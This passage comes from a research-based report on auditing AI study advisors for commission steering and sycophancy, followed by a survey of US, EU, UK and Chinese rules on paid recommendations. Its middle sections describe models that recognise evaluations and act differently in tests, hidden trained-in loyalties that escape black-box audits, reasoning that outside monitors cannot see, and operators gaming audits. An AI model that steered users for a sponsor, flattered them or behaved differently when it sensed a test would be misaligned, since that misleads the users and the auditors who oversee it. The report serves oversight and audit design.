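Asking for a table reduced GPT-4o's sponsored recommendations to zero, while an operator instruction in the system prompt to serve only the customer reduced them from 45% to 26%. These results barely depended on the judge. With the table request, the open models' average rate of sponsored recommendations was between 1% and 2% under all three judges.

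The request for a table also told the model to choose the cheapest acceptable flight, and that instruction without a table did nearly as well on the open models, so we can't credit the table alone. Students rarely want the cheapest acceptable university, but they could ask for a table of fees, likely debt, entry requirements and graduate jobs before any recommendation. This seems sensible, though the experiment didn't test it. A table would also omit any university missing from the advisor's catalogue.

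### Testing the version that people use

Most researchers send their questions through a developer interface, or API, which lets a program query the model directly. Students use an app or a website, where the company may add its own instructions, filters and search tools. The API and the app or website can give different advice even when the model has the same name.

Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical prompts to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both the API and the website. One of their nine tests measured sycophancy with pairs of stories about a personal conflict. The second story reversed who was in the wrong, so a model that sided with the writer both times was flattering the writer at least once. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28.4 points better on this test through the API than through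 the website, and Gemini 3 Flash in its fast mode scored 19 points better. Testing only the API would have made these chatbots seem much less sycophantic than they were on the website.

The researchers then gave the API versions system prompts that had circulated online as the chatbots' own. Across the nine tests, the average gap in scores fell only from 6.5 to 6.4 points. The prompts may have been incomplete or out of date, and the companies may have been running slightly different models in the API and the chatbots. An auditor who has a product's prompt and the name of its model may therefore still be unable to reproduce the product's behaviour.

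The gap between a model's behavior through the API and on its website can go in either direction, so an auditor can't correct API results by a fixed amount. Kirgis and colleagues ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, in which a simulated user talked about conspiracies, delusions or pseudoscience. GPT-4o behaved nearly twice as badly through the API as on the ChatGPT website. ChatGPT-5 behaved worse on the website, but the gap was smaller.

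Web search adds another difference between the API and the website. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent each shopping question to the API a fraction of a second after the website had answered it. On average, ChatGPT's two answers shared only 12% of their source websites. Two answers from the ChatGPT website to the same question shared 26%, so random variation doesn't explain all of the difference. For a study advisor, different sources could mean that one answer relies on independent guides and the other on universities' marketing.

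Companies can also dispute an audit by pointing to the difference between a developer interface and a public chatbot. In early 2024, experts judged half of several AI models' answers to voters' questions inaccurate, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI doesn’t have all the answers* (2024). Meta replied that its Llama 2 was a model for developers, not what the public would use to ask about elections. The testers pointed out that public chatbots ran on it. But they acknowledged, in a version of the article in the Las Vegas Sun, that the developer interfaces they had used didn't always give the same answers as the web chatbots.

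Testing the website itself is slower, and a company's terms of service may forbid automated queries. Wang and colleagues limited themselves to 150 queries every three hours. At that rate, the 784 trials needed to detect a 10-point effect would take about 16 hours, which is manageable for one advisor and one sponsor. For a larger audit, a reasonable compromise is to run most trials through the API, repeat a random subset on the website, and use the website's results wherever the two disagree.

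## What outside tests miss and which records auditors need

Even a careful test on the public website shows only how one version of an advisor answered a set of invented students on the days of the test. If the operator updates the model in September, an audit from August may describe an advisor that no applicant will use. The auditor may not learn about the update, since the logged-out ChatGPT page doesn't show which model is answering. When Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues asked the chatbot, it named a model, but they had no way to verify the answer. Repeating the test every month would show that the advice had changed, but not what caused the change.

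Personalised advice is harder to test. *Persona Conditioning of Brand Recommendations in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Chat* (2026) cites an earlier audit in which a user's identity changed which universities and neighbourhoods a chatbot recommended, while the chatbot's explanations obscured the reason. An auditor can vary the traits in an invented profile, but can't easily imitate a year of a particular teenager's conversations.

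Some biases may appear only in rare circumstances. Suppose an advisor promotes University B only to would-be nurses whose parents will guarantee a loan, and that one student in 500 fits this description. An auditor who runs 400 trials with randomly drawn profiles has a 45% chance of never including such a student. Among a million users, 2,000 would fit the description. More generally, *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that a narrow preference trained into a model can escape outside testing when the auditor does not know whom it favours.

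### When a model recognises a test

The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests new models for the UK government. According to its report *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

If an advisor became impartial whenever it detected signs of a test, a paired test would understate the sponsorship effect. Suppose the true effect is 21 percentage points. The auditor would measure about 10 points if the advisor detected signs of a test in half of the trials, and no effect if it detected them in every trial.

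The 96% figure doesn't show that this happens, because a model can consider the possibility and then behave as usual. In Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2, investigators used tools that read the model's internal activity, and in 43% of transcripts they linked its awareness of a test to a concrete choice. But Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction, as cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*.

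It isn't obvious whether an advisor will behave better or worse in an audit than in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' decisions in safety tests and in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured did. A false description moved the results in the opposite direction from a true one. An advisor that interpreted an audit as a test of obedience to its operator might therefore promote the sponsor more in the audit than it does with real students.

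Models may also find ordinary requests for advice harder to recognise as tests than the tasks AISI used. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) describes an earlier benchmark of nine models. Given one random test and one random real conversation, the best model would have rated the test as more test-like 83% of the time, and 95% of the time when the transcripts showed models working as agents. Newer models may do better. An auditor can make recognition less likely by copying the style of real requests, including their spelling mistakes.

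Checking whether the advisor mentions a test isn't enough. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which compares such remarks in safety tests and in real traffic, warns that a model may recognise a test without saying so.

### Methods that need deeper access

With the operator's or developer's help, an auditor can read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Apollo Research (2026), a company that tests AI models, calls this a primary method of detecting test awareness. It might also reveal that an advisor chose B because of a line about partners. But reading the reasoning is becoming less dependable, because newer models can do more without writing it down. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a news report on AISI's findings, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes without writing down any working, while the limit for earlier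 models was about six minutes. Such a model would probably need little or no written reasoning to choose between two universities.

Replaying real conversations is more promising. Before releasing a model, OpenAI takes recent ChatGPT conversations, removes the old model's reply and has the new model write another. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that predictions of how often bad behaviour would occur were off by a median factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical prediction would be 15 or about 7, though some errors were far larger. GPT-5.2 also had trouble telling replays from real use, labelling 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and nearly all traditional tests.

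An auditor could adapt this method by replaying 2,000 real students' conversations twice, once with the full system prompt and once without the line about partner universities. The difference in how often the advisor recommends B would measure that line's effect on real users, including those with long histories.

The replay method needs private data. Outsiders can replay public collections of chatbot conversations instead, but when OpenAI tried this, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations and still could not measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. The method also replays only one reply at a time, so an auditor would miss steering that builds up over several turns.

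Neither method helps much with a preference that the auditor doesn't know to look for. In July 2026 Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026), in *Distill to Detect*, presented a way to make such a preference easier to see. It requires the suspect model and the base model from which someone developed it. The two give slightly different probabilities to the next word, even on unrelated subjects. The researchers attach a small trainable component to the base model and train it to imitate the suspect (a process called distillation) on 5,000 ordinary prompts. Training minimises

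average over prompts x of D_KL(P_suspect(· | x) ‖ P_copy(· | x))

where P stands for each model's next-word probabilities, and D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how badly the copy's probabilities match the suspect's. It is zero when they are identical. The component is too small to learn every difference between the models, so it learns mainly the strongest consistent one. If that is a hidden preference, the copy expresses it much more openly than the suspect did, and an automated auditor can find it by asking questions.

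The researchers tested the method on models with a planted preference for owls or for the soft drink Fanta.

| Preference | Base model | Sessions that found it in the suspect | Sessions that found it in the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owls | Llama-3.2-3B | 37% | 70% |
| Fanta | Llama-3.2-3B | 33% | 100% |
| Owls | Qwen3-4B | 12% | 40% |
| Fanta | Qwen3-4B | 8% | 47% |

Detection peaked with a small component and fell as the component grew, so an auditor has to try several sizes. The Qwen results are much weaker, and all these models are tiny compared with commercial chatbots. A liking for Fanta is also simpler than a tendency to recommend one university to certain students. The auditor needs the base model and the suspect model's output probabilities, so an ordinary developer interface isn't enough. Even a clear result would show whom the model favours, but not whether anyone paid for that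 preference.

### Records that answer what conversations cannot

Six kinds of record would settle most of the remaining questions.

| Record | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Contracts and commission schedules | Who pays the operator, how much for each option, and since when? |
| System prompts and their history | Did the operator tell the model to favour anyone, and when? |
| Ranking rules | Does payment move a university up the list before the model sees it? |
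| Partner catalogue | Which universities could the advisor never have recommended? |
| Training objectives | Did the developer reward users' approval, sales or something else? |
| Samples of real conversations | What did actual students hear, and how often? |

Auditors need a commission schedule that includes bonuses, because totals like those that Australian providers report can hide them. They also need every earlier version of the system prompt, with dates, because the operator may have recently deleted a problematic line. They may have to get the training objectives from the developer instead of the operator.

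An accurate record can also mislead auditors about the advice. An operator may have told a model to promote partners, but the model may have mostly ignored that instruction, as Claude 4.5 Opus did with the payday lenders. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes assessors who would work inside AI companies. They would review how a company has configured its monitoring software and then test whether that configuration catches misuse. An auditor could likewise read a ranking rule and then run it on sample students.

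### Comparing commissions with recommendations

With the commission schedule and the conversation logs, an auditor can estimate whether universities that pay more get more recommendations.

The auditor first turns the logs into a table with one row for each university that the advisor considered for each student, including those it didn't recommend. The auditor then adds the commission that applied to that university and course on the date of the conversation, entering zero for universities that pay nothing. Counsellors who don't know which universities pay then score how well each one suits the student. The auditor should set aside conversations in which the advisor malfunctioned. To identify these, *TourMart* (2026), a tool for auditing commission steering in AI travel agents, checks for refusals and repeated template messages.

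Suppose the result is 1,600 rows, with only two commission rates and two levels of match. (All the numbers are invented.)

| Match | Commission | Times considered | Times recommended | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 10% | 600 | 300 | 50% |
| Good | 25% | 200 | 120 | 60% |
| Poor | 10% | 200 | 20 | 10% |
| Poor | 25% | 600 | 120 | 20% |

Among equally good matches, the advisor recommended universities that pay 25% 10 percentage points more often than those that pay 10%, and the same was true among poor matches. An auditor without the match scores would see the opposite pattern, because most of the universities that pay 25% were poor matches. Overall, the advisor recommended them in 240 of 800 cases (30%) and those that pay 10% in 320 of 800 (40%). The margin of error on the average gap within match groups is about 5 points if the cases are independent. They aren't quite, because an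 advisor that recommends one university to a student is less likely to recommend another, so the auditor should calculate the margin from whole conversations.

Real data would have many rates and finer match scores, so the auditor would fit a formula instead:

log-odds of a recommendation = a + b × commission rate + c × match score

Here a sets the baseline, c measures how much the advisor responds to a better match, and b measures how much more often it recommends universities that pay more when the match is equally good. In the invented data, b is about 0.035 per percentage point. Raising the commission rate from 10% to 25% adds 0.53 to the log-odds, which turns a 50% chance of a recommendation into 63%. This differs from the 60% in the table because the formula uses a single b for good and poor matches. If tuition fees differ a lot, the commission amount is a better measure than the rate.

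Adding everything in the logs to the formula would be a mistake if the operator's ranking rule puts high payers first. The logs include each university's position in the list that the model received. Under such a rule, position is the means of steering, and an auditor who adjusted for it would remove the effect under investigation.

The formula also can't detect universities that are missing from the catalogue, because they have no rows. The auditor has to compare the catalogue with a full list of universities and count how often a better match was missing from it.

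### How unmeasured quality can mislead

A positive b doesn't prove that commissions caused the recommendations. Suppose some universities have excellent careers services, which the advisor knows about but the counsellors' scores don't reflect. An honest advisor ignores commissions and, among good matches, recommends those universities 70% of the time and the others 40%. If two-thirds of the high payers have excellent careers services but only one-third of the low payers do, the advisor will recommend high payers 60% of the time and low payers 50%, exactly as in the first two rows of the table.

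Unmeasured quality can also hide steering. If the universities that pay most are those struggling to attract students, an honest advisor would recommend them less often than other universities with the same match scores. An advisor that steered students towards them might therefore produce a b of zero.

The auditor can report how large an unmeasured difference would have to be to explain the result. In this example, excellent careers services would have to be twice as common among high payers and raise recommendations by 30 points. An experienced counsellor could judge whether that is believable.

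As with education agents, an auditor can learn more from a sudden rise in one university's commission than from commissions that stay the same. An AI advisor's operator can log every shortlist, so the auditor can compare those made before and after the rise. The system prompt's history and the ranking rules would show what else changed at the same time. The auditor could then replay the later conversations with only the payment-related changes reversed.

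### Privacy, trade secrets and gaming

Students tell advisors about their debts, their health and their parents' divorce, and they didn't agree to let an auditor read those conversations. Removing names isn't enough, because the remaining details can identify someone from a small town. OpenAI removed identifying information automatically, used only conversations from users who allowed it to use their data to improve its models, and published only totals. An auditor could go further by working on the operator's own computers and exporting only statistics. The comparison of commissions needs only a few facts from each conversation, so software could extract them and the auditor could check its accuracy by reading a small sample in full. The auditor would still see some private conversations, and students who allow the use of their data may differ from those who refuse.

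Trade secrecy is a better argument against publishing records than against letting an auditor inspect them. The University of Hull feared that competitors would work out its commission rates, but an accredited auditor bound to confidentiality could use those rates and publish only b and its margin of error. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) calls for outside evaluators to have the same access as employees. Apollo hopes to do this work itself, so it has an interest in that conclusion, and its argument is about dangerous behaviour by AI systems, not commissions. Some outside access is already becoming a legal requirement in the EU. The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, which brings independent audits and access to data for researchers, as Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues explain.

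Operators could also game an audit once they know what the auditor measures. They might rename a commission as a marketing fee, hand over a flattering selection of conversations or behave better towards accounts that look like testers'. The auditor can reduce these risks by asking for every payment from a university, whatever it is called, and checking some of them against the universities' financial records. The auditor should also draw the sample of conversations from the full log. It can publish its measures while keeping the test profiles secret. An operator could still falsify the log, but students who kept copies of their conversations could expose this.

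## Duties and payment rules that could bind AI advisors

An auditor who finds that an advisor steers students towards University B can publish the result, but the operator only has to change the product if it has broken a law or a contract. Governments and universities have tried four kinds of measures on education agents, and all four could apply to AI advisors.

| Measure | What it would require | Whom it would bind | Evidence of a breach |
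|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Recommend what the advisor would recommend if nobody paid | The operator, and the developer for habits that come from training | Paired tests, system prompts |
| Client knowledge | Tell the user who pays, and how much for each option | The operator | Saved answers compared with contracts |
| Regulator knowledge | Report payments, instructions and ranking rules | The operator | Reports compared with universities' accounts |
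| Payment | Take no money that depends on what the user chooses | The operator and the paying university | Financial records |

A payment ban is easier to enforce than a rule of conduct because an investigator only has to find the payment, not show that it changed the advice.

### American law on paid recommendations

The main federal law is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices and has no exemption for AI. Reed Smith's *FTC Proposes Policy Prohibiting Deceptive Steering of AI Products and Services* (2026) explains that a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer and affect their decision. Leaving out information can also be deceptive under this test.

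Wu and colleagues point out that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) already applies this to rankings that look objective but depend on payment. In 2020 it settled a case against LendEDU, a website that compared student loans and other financial products. The FTC alleged that LendEDU called its rankings objective while selling higher places to lenders, and the company agreed to pay $350,000. An AI advisor that called its university recommendations unbiased while taking payment to include universities would be doing much the same thing. The FTC could therefore also act if OpenAI's promise that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers turned out to be false.

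An operator that promises nothing is harder to pursue. In July 2026 the FTC proposed to close part of this gap in its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Under the proposal, a company is probably deceiving users if it steers an AI system away from the objectives they reasonably expect, unless it prominently tells them so. Ordinary errors don't count as deception, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026). The proposal names profit as a possible motive, but the FTC's announcement is about companies that distort answers for ideological ends and doesn't mention advertising. Comments closed on 31 July, and the FTC doesn't appear to have issued a final version.

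Sayyed (2026) makes the most useful criticism of the proposal in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, published by the think tank TechFreedom. He agrees that the company's motive is irrelevant and that a disclaimer buried in the terms of service is inadequate. But he argues that slogans such as "Meet your thinking partner" are too vague to count as a promise of neutral answers, and that the FTC would need evidence, such as surveys, of what consumers take them to mean. The proposal relies on a figure that people accept AI answers unchecked over 90% of the time. Sayyed replies that this shows how much people rely on the answers, not what they believe about the system's objectives.

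He also objects that some questions, such as what to do about a marriage, have no single best answer from which a regulator could measure a distortion. This is a serious problem for any attempt to treat flattery as deception. It matters much less for paid steering, because the regulator needs to know only that B paid, that the payment changed how often the advisor recommended B, and that the student wasn't told. It can establish all three without knowing which university is best. These facts are verifiable, and Sayyed wants to confine the policy to verifiable facts.

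EFF (2026), a digital-rights group, wants the FTC to withdraw the proposal. It argues that the proposal would violate the First Amendment by making the agency judge which AI answers are accurate enough. A narrower rule requiring advisors to disclose payments, such as "this university pays us 4,500 if you enrol", would be easier to defend, because US courts give the government more room to require purely factual, uncontroversial disclosures in commerce.

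### European rules

Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, it is always unfair to provide search results without clearly disclosing that someone paid for a product's higher ranking, so a regulator doesn't have to show that this changed anyone's decision. The directive defines ranking as the relative prominence of products, whatever technology the trader uses, so the order of a chatbot's recommendations could well count. But the rule covers responses to a "search query", and it is less certain that a long conversation about a student's future is one. If it isn't, the regulator would have to use the directive's general ban on hiding commercial intent and show that the omission was likely to affect an average consumer's choice.

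The Digital Services Act requires online platforms to label each advertisement and say who paid for it. Very large search engines, which have included ChatGPT since August, must also keep a public archive of the ads they show, starting about four months after designation. The archive will help researchers see which universities advertise to whom, but it is a poor tool for finding universities that an answer left out because they didn't pay.

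The EU's AI Act goes beyond disclosure and, since February 2025, has banned AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions, if significant harm results or is reasonably likely. It also bans systems that cause such harm by exploiting someone's age, disability, or social or economic situation. An advisor that pushed payday loans on people who couldn't pay their rent might break the second rule. If an advisor talked a student into B instead of A, a regulator would have to prove a manipulative technique, an impaired decision and significant harm. The operator could reply that the advisor merely described B warmly.

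### New laws and bills on chatbots

The *AI Advertising Disclosure Act* (2026), a bill before the US House of Representatives, is much better suited to AI advisors. Seth Magaziner introduced it on 25 August with support from two consumer organisations, according to *Magaziner Introduces Bill to Require AI Chatbots and Search Results to Disclose* (2026). It would apply to operators with more than 50,000 monthly users.

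Such an operator would have to disclose any commercial arrangement that influenced an answer, including its rankings or omissions. It would also have to disclose system prompts, retrieved sources or training data that a third party supplied or funded under such an arrangement. The disclosure would have to appear with or before the answer, be visible without scrolling, and remain in saved conversations. Users could ask whether a payment had affected anything they had read, and the operator couldn't instruct the model to deny it.

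The bill covers most of the ways payment reaches an advisor, including the catalogue of paying partners, but it has gaps. The operator would have to disclose the kind of relationship but not the amount, so a student would learn that both A and B pay, but not that B pays more than twice as much. The operator would also have to keep an up-to-date register of its deals, but would not have to publish it. A specialised study advisor with 40,000 monthly users would be exempt, even if it advised only on university choice.

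The bill's enforcement rules suit advice whose results appear slowly. Anyone injured by a violation could sue within two years of when they discovered it or reasonably could have, and could claim their actual financial loss or up to $1,000 per violation, whichever was greater. A student who can't prove what the other university would have cost over a lifetime could still recover some money. The FTC and state attorneys general could also sue operators.

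Utah already has a stricter rule for mental health chatbots. The Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health* (2025) requires them to label advertisements and disclose any sponsorship. It also bars them from using what a user says to choose which product to advertise or to tailor the advertisement. Each violation can carry a penalty of up to $2,500. The law covers chatbots that a reasonable person would expect to provide therapy or help with a mental health condition, so it does not cover a study advisor. If the same rule applied to all advice, it would prevent a chatbot from choosing a loan advertisement because a student had mentioned being short of money.

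### Rules on flattery

No rule in the United States or the EU specifically forbids a chatbot from telling an adult that a poor plan is excellent. The laws on advertising and deception are aimed at payments and false claims, not at the incentive to win a user's approval.

The closest American law is Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires operators of companion chatbots to take reasonable measures against manipulative techniques that prolong an emotional relationship with a minor, including "excessive praise designed to foster emotional attachment or prolong use". The law probably doesn't protect a 17-year-old who says they are leaning towards a private college and is told that this makes excellent sense, because the praise is for a decision and may not be designed to create attachment. It also excludes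 chatbots used specifically for educational purposes, and the operator of a college advisor might well claim that exception.

Other states have mostly regulated different things. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counted about 126 chatbot bills in 37 states by November. An August edition by Gluck and Fryc (2026) marked Washington's law as the only enacted one that deals with sycophancy. Oregon similarly limits manipulative techniques, but California's companion chatbot law does not, according to Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026).

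China's rules are broader on paper. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) describes measures, in force since 15 July 2026, that bar providers of human-like services from "excessively catering to users" and from emotionally manipulating them into unreasonable decisions. English translations differ on whether catering is forbidden by itself or only together with emotional dependency and damage to real relationships. The authorities were responding mainly to companion apps, so the measures may not cover a chatbot that ranks universities after the gaokao.

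State officials have also argued that existing law is enough. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025) reports that 42 attorneys general sent a letter in December 2025 demanding safeguards from OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and others. According to Fox Rothschild's summary, *40 State AGs Warn Against Delusional LLM Outputs* (2025), they treated sycophantic answers as "dark patterns", or designs that manipulate users, and suggested that companies could be liable under state laws on defective products and failure to warn. The letter is not a court judgment, and the cases behind it involved self-harm and violence. A lawsuit over advice to pursue an unsuitable degree would be much harder to win on the same theory.

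### A duty of loyalty

A fiduciary is someone, such as a doctor or lawyer, who must put a client's interests first. The duty of loyalty forbids fiduciaries from benefiting themselves at the client's expense without the client's consent. This duty requires more than deception law does, because an advisor can be disloyal without lying.

Erickson (2026) notes in *Who Does Your AI Work For?* that conversational AI currently has no fiduciary duty, and proposes one. Erickson argues that a company that designs a chatbot to look attentive, understanding and competent to advise takes on an advisor's responsibilities. The duty would fall on the companies that design and deploy the chatbot, which answers the objection that a tool can't owe anyone a duty. A fiduciary chatbot would disclose a conflict of interest, eliminate it or decline to answer. It would also protect private information and sometimes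 challenge the user's plans, even if this made the user less satisfied.

This is the only proposal discussed here that would cover both paid steering and flattery. Erickson presents it as a "provocation", though, and it leaves much unresolved. The first response it permits to a conflict of interest is disclosure, which experiments suggest protects people poorly. Erickson argues that such duties are feasible because law firms and medical practices meet them. But a lawyer who betrays a client can lose their licence to practise, and operators of AI advisors have no equivalent licence. The operators' directors also have duties to shareholders, who may want the company to earn commissions by steering users.

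Some users come to a chatbot for encouragement. A student who has accepted a university place and is frightened the night before moving needs reassurance, not a list of the university's weaknesses. Another student, who has until Friday to decide about a large loan, may ask for encouragement just as sincerely. A loyal advisor could be warm to both, but it would have to mention the loan to the second. In Erickson's example, a fiduciary could give a user who asks about vaping the information along with a warning. A workable duty would therefore regulate what the advisor leaves out while a decision is still open, but not its tone.

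The duty is harder to apply when people disagree about what the user's interests are. Suppose a student wants to study music, but the parents, who will pay, want accounting. Erickson accepts that "best interest" depends partly on culture and offers no way to settle such disputes. A court couldn't settle them either, but it could look at whether the advisor asked what the student wanted and could afford, and whether it gave the main risk of each option. The ban on self-dealing still applies when nobody can define the student's best interests, because a commission from the accounting school is never a legitimate reason to recommend accounting.

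A university's own chatbot poses a different problem because it recommends only that university's courses and nobody pays it a commission. Students expect this, as they expect a car dealer to recommend the dealer's own cars, and a full duty of loyalty would require the university to send applicants to its competitors. A narrower duty seems fairer. It would require the chatbot to say whose courses it covers, avoid phrases like "the best option for you", and admit when none of the courses fits. The federal bill would probably not require the chatbot even to say whose courses it covers, because the bill defines sponsored content by a deal with a third party. Students also wouldn't know to expect this bias if a college ran a general-looking advisor under another brand.

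### Britain's ban on investment commissions

The UK's Retail Distribution Review is the best-known attempt to remove a conflict of interest instead of managing it. Since the end of 2012, its rules have barred financial advisers from taking commission from companies whose investments they recommend to ordinary clients, and barred those companies from offering it. Clients instead agree a fee with the adviser, which they can have deducted from the investment. Advisers must also say whether they are "independent" or "restricted" to certain products or providers. The "restricted" label would suit a university's own chatbot.

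The consultancy Europe Economics evaluated the reform for the regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, in 2014. Sales of products that had paid high commissions fell, and sales of those that had paid little or none rose, as one would expect if commissions had been steering clients. Product prices fell by at least the amount of the old commissions, but some clients paid more for the advice itself. The evaluation compared outcomes before and after the reform, which also raised advisers' qualification requirements, so the commission ban may not explain all of the changes.

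Critics say that poorer clients lost access to advice. Suppose advising a client costs £1,000. The fee would be 0.5% of a £200,000 investment but 10% of a £10,000 one. Under the old system, commissions from large investments helped pay for advice on small ones, and clients who never saw a bill could think the advice was free. Several large banks stopped advising most ordinary customers around the time of the ban.

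Europe Economics found little evidence that advice had become much less available, and most advisers were willing to take more clients. In 2016, however, the government and the regulator concluded in their Financial Advice Market Review that advice was often too expensive for people with small sums. Both findings can be right, because an adviser may have room for new clients and still charge more than most people will pay. It is harder to say how much those people lost, since some would have received useful help and others would have been sold a product because it paid the adviser well.

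### Who pays when advice is cheap

AI weakens this objection considerably. If a long advising conversation costs 2 to run, University B's commission of 4,500 would pay for 2,250 of them, so advice doesn't need commissions to be affordable. Zhang Qi, the driver in Guangzhou, could use chatbots for his son because they were free. An operator also has to keep its course data current and attract users, so the cost is higher, but most of it doesn't rise with each student.

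AI advisors still need funding, and advertising now helps pay for free access to the largest chatbot. A ban modelled on the UK's would stop payments that depend on a recommendation or an enrolment. It could still allow labelled advertisements beside the answer, which give the operator less reason to favour a particular university. Poorer students would still be worse off in one respect, because others can pay to avoid the ads. A school system or a charity could fund an advisor without ads, although a government that funded one might be tempted to steer students towards the courses that cost it least.

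Operators would look for ways around a ban, as colleges and agents have. A university might pay for "data services", or give an operator exclusive access to its admissions statistics. The US bill's definition of a commercial arrangement, which includes money, data, preferential access and any other consideration, would be a good starting point for a ban too. No definition of payment would help if the operator bought the college, because it would then earn tuition fees instead of a commission and have more to gain from each enrolment than any agent.

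### Who should answer for bad advice

Australia makes education providers responsible for the agents they engage. Under the same rule, University B would be responsible for what an AI advisor tells students while B is paying it. One attraction is that regulators already know B and can penalise it, whereas a foreign operator with no local office could more easily ignore them. Another is that B can insist on access to the advisor's records before signing a contract.

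But B gains from the steering, so it has little reason to look for steering. B may also be one of 200 partners and not know about the instruction that put it first. And when a chatbot flatters a student into a bad choice without being paid to, there is no paying institution to hold responsible.

The operator is usually the better target for legal duties, because it takes the money, writes the system prompt and chooses the catalogue. The US bill puts its duties on the operator. Courts may already hold operators responsible for simple errors. Wu and colleagues mention that Air Canada had to honour a refund policy its chatbot had invented. The Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. However, the case was about a false statement, and an AI advisor can usually steer people without making one.

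Developers should be responsible for what an operator cannot see or change, such as a tendency to agree with users that comes from training or a hidden preference for a brand. Developers also influence how readily a model follows an instruction that harms the user, as the differences between models in the payday-loan test suggest.

A student can't be expected to work out which company caused the bad advice. The law could let the student claim the whole loss from the operator, and let the operator recover a share from the developer or the university if their records show they contributed. Because the operator would pay first, it would have a strong reason to require those records in its contracts. It would also need to show that it took reasonable care to guard against influences it didn't invite, such as planted web pages.

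### What a code on flattery could measure

The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, objected to the Washington bill because "excessive praise" is a subjective standard that leaves companies guessing (*Washington's companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended*). The objection is fair, because reasonable people can disagree about whether a compliment is excessive. The words "designed to" also require proof of what the company intended.

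A code could avoid both problems by measuring changes in advice instead of counting compliments. The most useful figure would be the leaning effect when the student gives an irrelevant reason, such as the brochure being on top of the pile. The code would have to fix the baseline, because otherwise companies would choose the one that made them look better. A second figure could compare how often the advisor omits a plan's main risk, such as the size of the loan, when the user favours the plan and when the user doesn't. A third should show whether the recommendation still changes when the user gives a good reason.

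Nobody knows what the limit should be. A limit of zero might forbid chatbots that do more good than harm, like the ordinary chatbot in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, which flattered its users but still seemed to help them. It would be sensible to require operators to publish the figures for a few years before setting a limit. Enforcing a limit as low as five points would also take very large tests.

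The code could also require companies to test for sycophancy before every major update and to name a person with the authority to stop the release. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy when it released the flattering version of GPT-4o.

If an American government limited how agreeable a chatbot may be, companies would probably challenge the limits on free-speech grounds. Buyers of AI advisors, such as school districts and universities, face fewer obstacles. They can write the tests into their contracts, much as British universities write the national code into their contracts with agents, and can stop paying if the advisor fails.
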